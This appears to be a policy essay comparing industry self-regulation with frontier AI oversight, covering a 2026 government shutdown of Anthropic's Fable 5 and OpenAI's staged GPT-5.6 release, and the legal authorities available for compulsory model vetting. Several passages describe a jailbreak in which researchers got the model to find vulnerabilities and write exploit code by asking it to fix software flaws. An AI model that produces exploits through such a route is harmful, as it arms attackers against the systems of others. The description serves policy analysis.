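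The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade body, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing pollution but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association never expelled anyone for falling short.

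In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked, using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories must report their toxic emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, including the years just before the programme began. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

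Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so the study weighted each one by the inverse of the smallest spill that requires an emergency report. That threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for a mild one like isopropyl alcohol, so one pound of the most toxic chemicals counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

King and Lenox then estimated how much pollution to expect from a facility of a given size in a given part of the industry, and subtracted this from its actual emissions. If a paint factory is expected to emit 1,000 weighted units but emits 1,300, it is dirtier than its peers, even if it emits far less than a huge synthetic fibre plant. They standardised these differences and averaged them for each company, which let them compare how quickly members and non-members improved.

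Members were dirtier than similar companies when the programme began, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. A stricter analysis, which compares each company with itself over time, found no significant difference, but it depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that membership made companies worse, but more confident that it did not make them better.

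They suggest some companies joined for protection. If a dirty company can display the same badge as a clean one, outsiders find it harder to tell them apart, and the dirty company has less reason to change.

The study's models explain only a small part of why some companies improved more than others, and members may have reported their emissions more honestly. The industry's total toxic emissions also fell by nearly half. Non-members started to improve faster after 1990, possibly because the programme drew attention to them. If so, Responsible Care did some good, but only among non-members.

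By 2002 the industry had tightened Responsible Care, replacing the old codes and adding a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The research directly helped improve Responsible Care, according to a federal government report that King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. Measurement by outsiders seems to have led to improvements that ten years of self-assessment had not.

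### Nuclear operators and the conditions for success

American nuclear operators had more success with self-regulation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox discuss, considered INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

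INPO also had the backing of a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could shut down a plant. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice showed the commission its assessment of a member. Each time the commission then did its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored INPO's private advice therefore risked losing the income from a power station.

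The table compares the two programmes with frontier AI:

| | Chemical companies, 1990s | Nuclear operators | American frontier AI companies, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | About 180 in the association | Far fewer | About six |
| Competition | Ordinary | Limited by regulation | Intense |
| Who checks the promises | Each company | INPO's inspectors | Each company, with outside evaluators at some |
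| Legally required data on results | Toxic emissions | Safety incidents | Very little |
| Regulator that can act on a bad assessment | None for the codes | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | None |

AI companies share one of INPO's main advantages because there are only a few of them. They can all meet in one room, and each would notice if another stopped taking part. They also share a reputation. A break-in by one company's model makes people worry about every company's models, just as the Bhopal disaster harmed chemical companies that had nothing to do with it.

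In other respects frontier AI looks more like Responsible Care, and in some it is worse off. INPO's members could share safety lessons fairly freely because they hardly competed for customers, whereas an AI company that admits to a fault may help a rival. The White House accord of September 2026 requires outside auditors, but no regulator can shut anything down based on their findings. The threat of a law may take the regulator's place, but only while companies think Congress might pass one.

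The lack of data is the most serious difference. A law made every factory report its emissions, whether or not it had joined the voluntary programme, so King and Lenox could show that the programme had failed. Nothing comparable exists for AI, so researchers like Wang and Stelling have to score what companies write about themselves. Even people who want the promises to stay voluntary have good reason to support compulsory reporting of incidents and test results, because outsiders could then find out whether the promises work.

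### Vague promises or bad faith

Defenders of the companies can reasonably reply to the low scores that the White House asked sixteen very different businesses for the same loosely worded commitments, and that a company can't be blamed for failing a test written two years later. Wang and colleagues partly agree. They call several of the commitments too vague to judge and recommend more precise ones, tailored to what each company does.

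But vague wording can also raise scores. The promise to advance AI safety research is very vague, and 12 of the 16 companies earned the point for it because almost any research qualifies. At most two companies earned the point for a programme to detect insider threats. That promise is much more specific, so vague wording doesn't explain the low number, though secrecy may.

Vagueness is also a weaker excuse for the safety frameworks, which the companies wrote themselves. When xAI changed "would" to "may", and Google DeepMind removed a figure from a threshold, each replaced more precise wording that it had already published.

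None of this proves bad faith. A company may have an honest reason to revise a threshold, and its lawyers may dislike firm wording now that California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. Readers can't tell from the documents which explanation is right, and the public is equally exposed either way. The explanation matters more for choosing a remedy, because better drafting can fix a vague promise but will do little about a company that doesn't intend to keep a clear one.

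Anthropic's promise to pause was clearer than most, and there is no evidence that the company was insincere when it made it. Anthropic dropped the promise openly when competitors had not followed and Congress had not acted, and more careful wording would not have changed either fact.

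## Whether informal cooperation stays voluntary: the Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 releases

A company can rewrite its own promises, but it may find it much harder to refuse officials who can damage its business, even when no law requires it to agree. Two cases in June 2026 showed how much choice companies have. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after their release. Two weeks later, at the White House's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to customers whose names it had first sent to the government.

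### Fable 5, from testing to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is meant for the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company's staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic also says the government explicitly approved the launch.

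Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the administration had approved 111 organisations to receive the earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

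Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, one of its largest investors, found that they could bypass Fable's safeguards by asking it to read a piece of software and fix the flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

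The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to act and no earlier warning that officials saw Fable as a threat to national security. David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that other officials said they spent hours asking the company to work with them. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company never refused to resolve the issue. Both accounts could be partly true if Amodei refused to withdraw the model but offered to keep working on the jailbreak, but nobody has published a record of the calls.

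Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a licence, including the company's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and cited export-control laws, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone. Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter would cut off all users. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official cited in Axios's *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

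### What it took to lift the order

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by that Sunday. According to the same official, they wanted to prove the company had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA decided the changes were not good enough. Anthropic made more changes, and the heads of the various agencies gradually approved them.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to an approved list of more than 100 American companies and agencies, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He said he lifted them because Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *US government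 allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

The main technical change was a new classifier, a small AI system that checks what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that, within days, some users complained that Fable had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions.

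The shutdown probably took very little away from attackers. When Anthropic repeated Amazon's experiment on weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, many of them found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outside experts made the same point. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse its decision.

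The government still had a reasonable argument. Fable has the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, so a gap in those safeguards could expose far more than the same gap in GPT-5.5. Sacks said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replies that it deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and that Amazon's technique reached only this safety margin, not the dangerous abilities beyond it. It adds that CAISI's researchers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, though this is Anthropic's own summary of their findings, and CAISI had been told to pause its public reports.

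A jailbreak of Fable also doesn't explain the shutdown of Mythos 5 well, because Mythos 5's users were selected partners who already had the hacking abilities that Fable's safeguards were meant to block. Officials may have included Mythos 5 only because it is the same underlying model. But worry about who had access, such as the Korean company, would explain the shutdown better, and would also explain why approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* notes that the immediate cause of the ban is hotly debated.

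Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave Congress a partial explanation in July. He said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to.

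### GPT-5.6, from request to general release

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Anthropic's shutdown. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to release it first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a source who said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure every relevant part of government had tested and approved the model.

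Sam Altman told staff on 25 June that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. The preview began the next day with about 20 organisations, which OpenAI did not name, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI executives said they sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it, but could not share details of how officials decided, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

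In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objects to making this kind of process the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses and people who defend computer systems. OpenAI had rated Sol, the strongest version, below "Critical" for hacking under its own safety framework, but still gave uncertainty about the model's abilities as one reason for a phased release. The government may therefore have asked for a stricter version of something OpenAI was willing to do anyway.

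CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, but a White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the delay made the model safer.

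### The argument for a power to act quickly

Suppose Amazon had found a universal jailbreak that anyone could have used to attack hospitals. Officials would have needed to act within hours, and Congress could not have passed a law in time. A company convinced that its model was safe might have refused to withdraw it, as Sacks says Amodei did, and officials relying on voluntary cooperation could not have forced the company to comply.

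The Commerce Department defended its handling of the case partly by pointing to its speed. Its spokesman, Benno Kass, said that "in just two weeks" it had worked to protect both security and America's lead in AI, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic also supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute to govern how that power is used.

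The case for such a power is strong, but Fable 5 is a weak example of its use. Officials used a rule about foreigners to stop a product that Americans were using too. Peter Swire told Scientific American that their real goal was to block everyone. The order also kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such controls could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Glasswing partners also lost a tool they were using to repair their own software. A power designed for such cases could have let officials order a new filter or suspend Fable's help with code analysis, while leaving the rest of the service running.

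### Cooperation did not protect Anthropic

Anthropic let the government test Fable before launch and says it got approval. Three days after the release, it received an order that did not explain the danger. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about this in a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They asked when officials first raised their concerns, and whether Anthropic had received the factual basis for them and a chance to fix the problem.

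Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage companies from being open with the government. A developer that finds a flaw in its own model now has to consider that reporting it could take the model off the market. Outside researchers may also hesitate to report flaws. Amazon reported a bug to its business partner and to officials, and within two days nobody could use the product. Some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched".

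Officials dispute that Anthropic cooperated fully. They complained about the organisations it had added to the Mythos list and said it had dismissed Amazon's report. They also said it had failed to "honor" the June executive order, although the order gives companies no duties.

So far, the shutdown seems to have led to more cooperation. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work beside official testers, and computing power for their research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which open hostility with the administration could have disrupted. A company in that position will hand over whatever officials ask for, but it has less reason to volunteer bad news that officials don't know about.

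### De facto licensing

Many observers concluded that the United States now licensed frontier models in practice. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the libertarian R Street Institute, said that vetting was "not voluntary at all", according to the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*. He feared that "politically unfavored actors" would have to withdraw models late on a Friday to satisfy particular officials. Thierer also thought Anthropic was partly to blame. In a post quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, he said the company had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature" by inviting controls on frontier models.

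Dean Ball had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the June order. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, quote his complaint that the "informal" regime sets no firm limits on state power. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the August framework as "soft compliance". Gao reports her view that companies have no room to refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

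The five Democratic senators who complained about unpredictable oversight asked in their letter of 4 August what standards officials use to decide that a model is a national security risk, and what legal authority lets them restrict it, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office. They accepted that the administration may have been responding to real dangers, but argued that even a justified intervention can do harm if nobody can predict the next one, because customers may switch to Chinese models that seem more dependable. They wanted Congress to write the process into law and asked for a reply within 30 days, according to MeriTalk.

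The White House says that companies remain free to decide when to launch. If so, a company could decline a request like the one OpenAI received without being punished. OpenAI agreed, so its case doesn't show whether that is true, but two officials have suggested that a refusal would have consequences. One told Axios in June that any future model above the Mythos level would need to go through the government before release. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the path in the June order. After what happened to Anthropic, a sensible company would take Kessler's statement as a threat, so "de facto licensing" seems a fair description of how model releases worked in the summer of 2026.

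Informal licensing can be quick. GPT-5.6 waited 13 days for general release, and a new federal agency with application forms and a backlog could easily take longer. The main drawback is that Anthropic and OpenAI could not read the criteria or challenge a refusal in June, whereas an applicant for an ordinary licence can do both.

### Did the government favour OpenAI?

| | Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 |
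|---|---|---|
| When officials acted | Three days after release | Before release |
| What they used | An order backed by penalties | A request |
| Main reason reported | A jailbreak | "Mythos-like" capability |
| Customers with access in the meantime | None for two weeks, then more than 100 organisations for Mythos 5 only | About 20 organisations at first |
| Time until general access | 19 days | 13 days |
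| Known changes | A new classifier | "Many changes", not described |

The administration treated Anthropic more harshly, and some officials disliked the company. One told Axios, "They screwed us." Officials were also annoyed that Anthropic had enlisted a security expert whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, celebrated the order. Jassy had raised concerns about all frontier models, but only Anthropic received a letter.

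However, OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had not yet released its model, so officials could get what they wanted by asking. Officials say they also began by asking Anthropic. The request to OpenAI makes it less likely that they simply wanted to hurt Anthropic. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concludes from it that Anthropic was not being singled out.

GPT-5.6 Sol is a better comparison for Fable than GPT-5.5, which officials could have left alone because it was weaker overall, even though Amazon's technique also worked on it. In OpenAI's tests, Sol scored 73.5% on a benchmark of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 74.2% for Mythos Preview. Officials scrutinised both companies' new models closely, as we would expect if they applied one standard based on hacking ability.

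The evidence of favouritism would be stronger if a test showed that the same jailbreak worked equally well on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and officials then made different decisions about the two models. A draft of Lutnick's letter written before Jassy's call would suggest that the jailbreak was a pretext, although the draft might also reflect the NSA's earlier concern about foreign access. It would also help to know whether officials let OpenAI supply customers with foreign ties like the Korean company's.

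The government has not published CAISI's test results or the rule for approving customers, and OpenAI has not described what it changed. The House members asked Lutnick whether his department had tested every model against the same standard. A full answer would do more to settle the matter than anonymous remarks about personalities.

### What a written procedure would have changed

The table sets out what happened at five points and what a written procedure could have required instead.

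| Step | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 | A possible written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 90 minutes, by Anthropic's account | A request shortly before launch | Written notice a day ahead, unless an official certifies an emergency |
| Evidence | Verbal, by Anthropic's account | Not public | The company gets the test report and can try to reproduce it |
| Standard | None published for judging a jailbreak | "Mythos-like" capability, undefined | A published scale, with a score that triggers action |
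| Time limit | "Until further notice" | None announced | The restriction ends after 72 hours unless officials renew it with reasons |
| Appeal | Negotiation with several agencies | Negotiation | A technical panel that answers within a week |

Written notice would at least have settled whether officials asked Amodei to withdraw Fable and what he replied. Written approval before launch would have been just as useful, because Anthropic says it had permission and officials say it ignored the proper process.

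Sharing the evidence would probably have made the most difference. Anthropic had Amazon's report but had to guess that it was the basis for the order. If officials had confirmed this and explained what worried them, both sides could have run the technique on GPT-5.5 that afternoon and argued about the result. Some evidence might have had to stay secret. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had used the jailbreak, though Anthropic said the White House never mentioned this to the company. Officials could have shown such intelligence to employees with security clearances.

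A standard for jailbreaks is harder to write. Anthropic has proposed scoring each one on four criteria: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. Suppose officials gave Amazon's technique invented scores of 1, 3, 7 and 9 out of 10. Added ability scores low because the technique adds little that weaker models can't do, and ease of discovery scores high because anyone might think of asking a model to fix some code. The average is 5, which sounds moderately serious. But if the rule required a high score for added ability before officials could act, they would have left Fable online. Anthropic's outline does not settle how to combine the scores, which could decide a case like this one.

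The June order's 30-day limit would not have shortened either delay. A 72-hour limit might have, although CAISI and the NSA thought Anthropic's first fixes were inadequate and could have renewed the restriction. Short limits are most useful when many restrictions are mistaken. If officials shut down ten models a year and only one is dangerous, the nine mistaken shutdowns cause 162 days of lost service at 18 days each, but 27 days if each ends after three.

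An appeals panel would have given Anthropic a single place to make its case. Without one, the House members had to ask who in the administration could restore access. The panel would probably have deferred to the NSA on how much risk the country should accept, though, so Anthropic might still have lost.

A written procedure would have left several things unchanged. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. A written standard that required them would keep every frontier model off the market. OpenAI would probably have agreed to a two-week preview even with a clear right to refuse, because it wanted the government's goodwill for its next launch. A procedure for model releases would not have stopped Lutnick's letter unless it also limited his use of export controls, which come from a separate law.

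## What the administration can require without Congress

Howard Lutnick's letter took two models off the market under an export law, although Congress had never passed a law about releasing AI models. Officials who wanted to make testing compulsory would need a similar power, because the president can give orders to a private company only if the Constitution or a statute allows it. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that no law gave him that power, and the government returned the mills.

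Suppose officials want every frontier company to submit its models for testing 21 days before release. They could pursue this in four ways:

| Form | Who has to obey | How officials enforce it | How easily it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Nobody | Goodwill, or fear of other powers | Either side can drop it at any time |
| Executive order | Federal agencies, and companies only where a statute lets the president bind them | The president can dismiss officials who ignore it | The next president can revoke it with a signature |
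| Agency rule | Anyone the statute behind it lets the agency regulate | Usually fines or the loss of a licence | The agency usually has to consult and give reasons, or a court can strike the rule down |
| Statute | Everyone it covers | Agencies, prosecutors and courts | Congress has to pass another law, or a court has to find it unconstitutional |

The June 2026 executive order could therefore require the NSA to build a test, but could not by itself require Anthropic to take it. Lutnick's letter was an order to one company under existing rules, so he could issue it much faster than he could write a new rule, and withdraw it just as quickly.

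### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that the government could get what it needed for the Korean War. Title I lets the president "require acceptance and performance" of contracts and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on the conditions he thinks necessary for national defence. As Rozenshtein explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), Title I plainly lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' for a product that a company already sells, including software. The government used the allocation power during the Korean War to ration metals such as copper and aluminium, but presidents have barely used it since.

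Title VII lets the government collect information from companies, and President Biden relied on it in his October 2023 executive order on AI. The order required companies building very large models to tell the government about their training, cybersecurity and safety test results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023). It did not require them to hand over a model or wait for approval. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, objected to the use of this law, noting that much of the order was about social harms such as discrimination and job losses. No court ruled on the question before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

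Ball and Frazier doubt that the act could support compulsory vetting. Title I covers contracts for national defence, and Title III covers loans and grants. They call Title VII a "potpourri" of provisions for administering the act. The government normally uses Title VII's information-gathering power to take testimony or inspect a company's books and property to find weak points in military supply chains. They think an order to disclose a model does not fit neatly under any of these provisions.

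Lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI were more optimistic in 2024. Their memorandum, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, lists the act among several "particularly promising" powers, along with export regulations and emergency economic powers, which Ball and Frazier dismiss. But the lawyers also accept that a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation, which narrows the disagreement. Taking an unreleased model and attacking it for three weeks is much further from anything the act describes than demanding the results of tests a company has already run, which is fairly close to inspecting its books.

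Officials might instead try to order a copy of the model under Title I. Rozenshtein thinks such a case would depend on whether the government was asking for an existing product or a new one. The act's regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, though the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. This is a problem for testers because they want unreleased models with the safeguards removed, which no company sells.

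A release ban would be harder still to justify. The government would have to use the allocation power to keep a product away from civilians. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must first find that a material is "scarce and critical" and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Copper was scarce in 1951 because a pound used in a shell could not go into a refrigerator. When one customer uses a model, others can still use it, although the chips that run it are limited. Under the major questions doctrine, courts are also sceptical when officials claim vast powers from ambiguous wording.

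The act is also a poor basis for anything permanent. Most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them, and one recent extension lasted only eight months, to 30 September 2026. The administration was still using Title III after that date. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for refineries on 8 October. In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the act by five years but restrict Title I's priority powers to declared emergencies and disasters.

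Title VII lets the government sponsor agreements between companies that might otherwise break antitrust law, a power that may be more useful to the administration than compulsion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, the section that contains this power is among the few that do not expire. If officials could show that a common test period served national defence, frontier companies might be able to agree on one without the legal risk of a private agreement.

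### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad and block dealings in property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The Treasury uses it for sanctions, and those on Russia already cover some cloud services, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The government could therefore probably use IEEPA to stop American companies from serving a particular hostile state or hacking group.

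The main objection to using IEEPA for a general release ban is that a sale by an American company to an American customer may involve no foreign interest. The act's Berman Amendment also bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The Supreme Court has recently shown that it will enforce the act's limits. By February 2026 it had struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, which relied on IEEPA. Ball and Frazier think courts would reject a vetting scheme based on IEEPA or the Communications Act of 1934, because it would stretch the law's meaning.

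### How export controls reached a model already on sale

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. The department's regulations also treat a company's release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export").

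The department can apply these rules to one company immediately by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells the company it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that officials have used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lutnick's letter had a much broader purpose. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The procedure applied whether or not the product was already on sale, because each new use by a foreigner could count as a new export.

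Harvard Law Review found that the letter cited two provisions. One lets the government set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other restricts exports for military-intelligence use in a short list of countries, including Russia and China. But the letter applied to foreigners from every country and did not identify any military-intelligence use.

Whether the letter was lawful depends largely on what the company "exports" when a foreigner uses a model:

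- **The weights.** These are the technology itself, so controls on them fit the law well. But ordinary users never receive the weights of a closed model, so such controls would mainly affect foreign employees.
- **The answers.** Rozenshtein thinks that an answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. That would support blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if the company's filters did not work.
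- **Access to the model.** In a 2016 rule, the department explained that "potential access" to a technology does not reveal it and so is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls.

The department could reply that access is more than potential when a foreign company can put millions of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has complained about Chinese developers doing this. The Harvard Law Review doubts the argument would work, because people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version they buy, and the regulations don't treat releasing that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

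Some lawyers think the government had a good case. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, written by an export attorney, calls the government's position "persuasive" and argues that officials who fear a leak should stop the export first and settle the technical dispute later. Rozenshtein, who filed a brief on Anthropic's side in its dispute with the Pentagon, still calls the legal framework "at least facially plausible". But he points out that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which its members presumably thought existing law didn't cover.

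The courts have not settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a startup, sued over the letter in late June, arguing among other things that Fable's outputs are informational materials. Lutnick lifted the controls about a week later, which probably gave the government an argument that the case was moot.

### A standing procedure based on export controls

The Commerce Department could go further and publish a rule. It might require a licence before foreigners use any model whose hacking ability exceeds a set threshold, and waive that requirement if CAISI had tested the model for 21 days. The export law exempts most of the department's decisions from the usual public comment requirements and from ordinary court review, so a company challenging the rule would mostly have to argue that it exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

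Such a rule would work only while companies can't tell who their users are. Suppose a hypothetical new model earns $100 million a week, $40 million of it from foreign users. If the company must withhold the model from everyone for three weeks, it loses $300 million. If it can check nationality, it can launch to Americans at once and lose $120 million. It would therefore pay up to $180 million for a system to check users, and the rule would then no longer delay its American launch.

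The rule also could not keep a model from an American criminal, and it might not cover open-weight models, because the regulations exempt software that its developer has published widely. The next administration could drop the rule. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind a Biden-era rule, published four months earlier, that had put some model weights on the control list. Just Security argues that without broader safety rules, the department may have no option except private letters to individual companies, which leave everyone else unsure what the threat is.

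### Procurement, and what happened when Anthropic refused

The government has much more freedom as a customer. No company has a right to a federal contract, so the government could refuse to buy any model that CAISI had not tested for 21 days before release. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Such terms bind only companies that want the business, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that officials can push those companies hard.

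The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would either treat Claude as a danger to national security by designating the company a supply-chain risk, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply it without the restrictions.

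Anthropic refused. On the 27th Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Mayer Brown (2026) explains that formal designations followed in early March under section 3252 of the military code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

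| | Federal district court, San Francisco, 27 August | Federal appeals court, Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it stops working, whatever the motive |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, Anthropic had refused a contract term |
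| Did Anthropic get a fair process? | No, it should have had a hearing first | Yes, it could respond afterwards |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin found that the record did not support the Pentagon's fears. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon tested each version of a model before using it, or that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon was using it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who had written the case for it emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide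 ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

The appeals court viewed the same technology differently. It reasoned that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, since it could not use systems "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic could train each version to behave differently. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were "noble" but found them irrelevant under the 2018 act. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the act covered deception and sabotage, not a supplier that openly enforces its own terms, and warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same threat.

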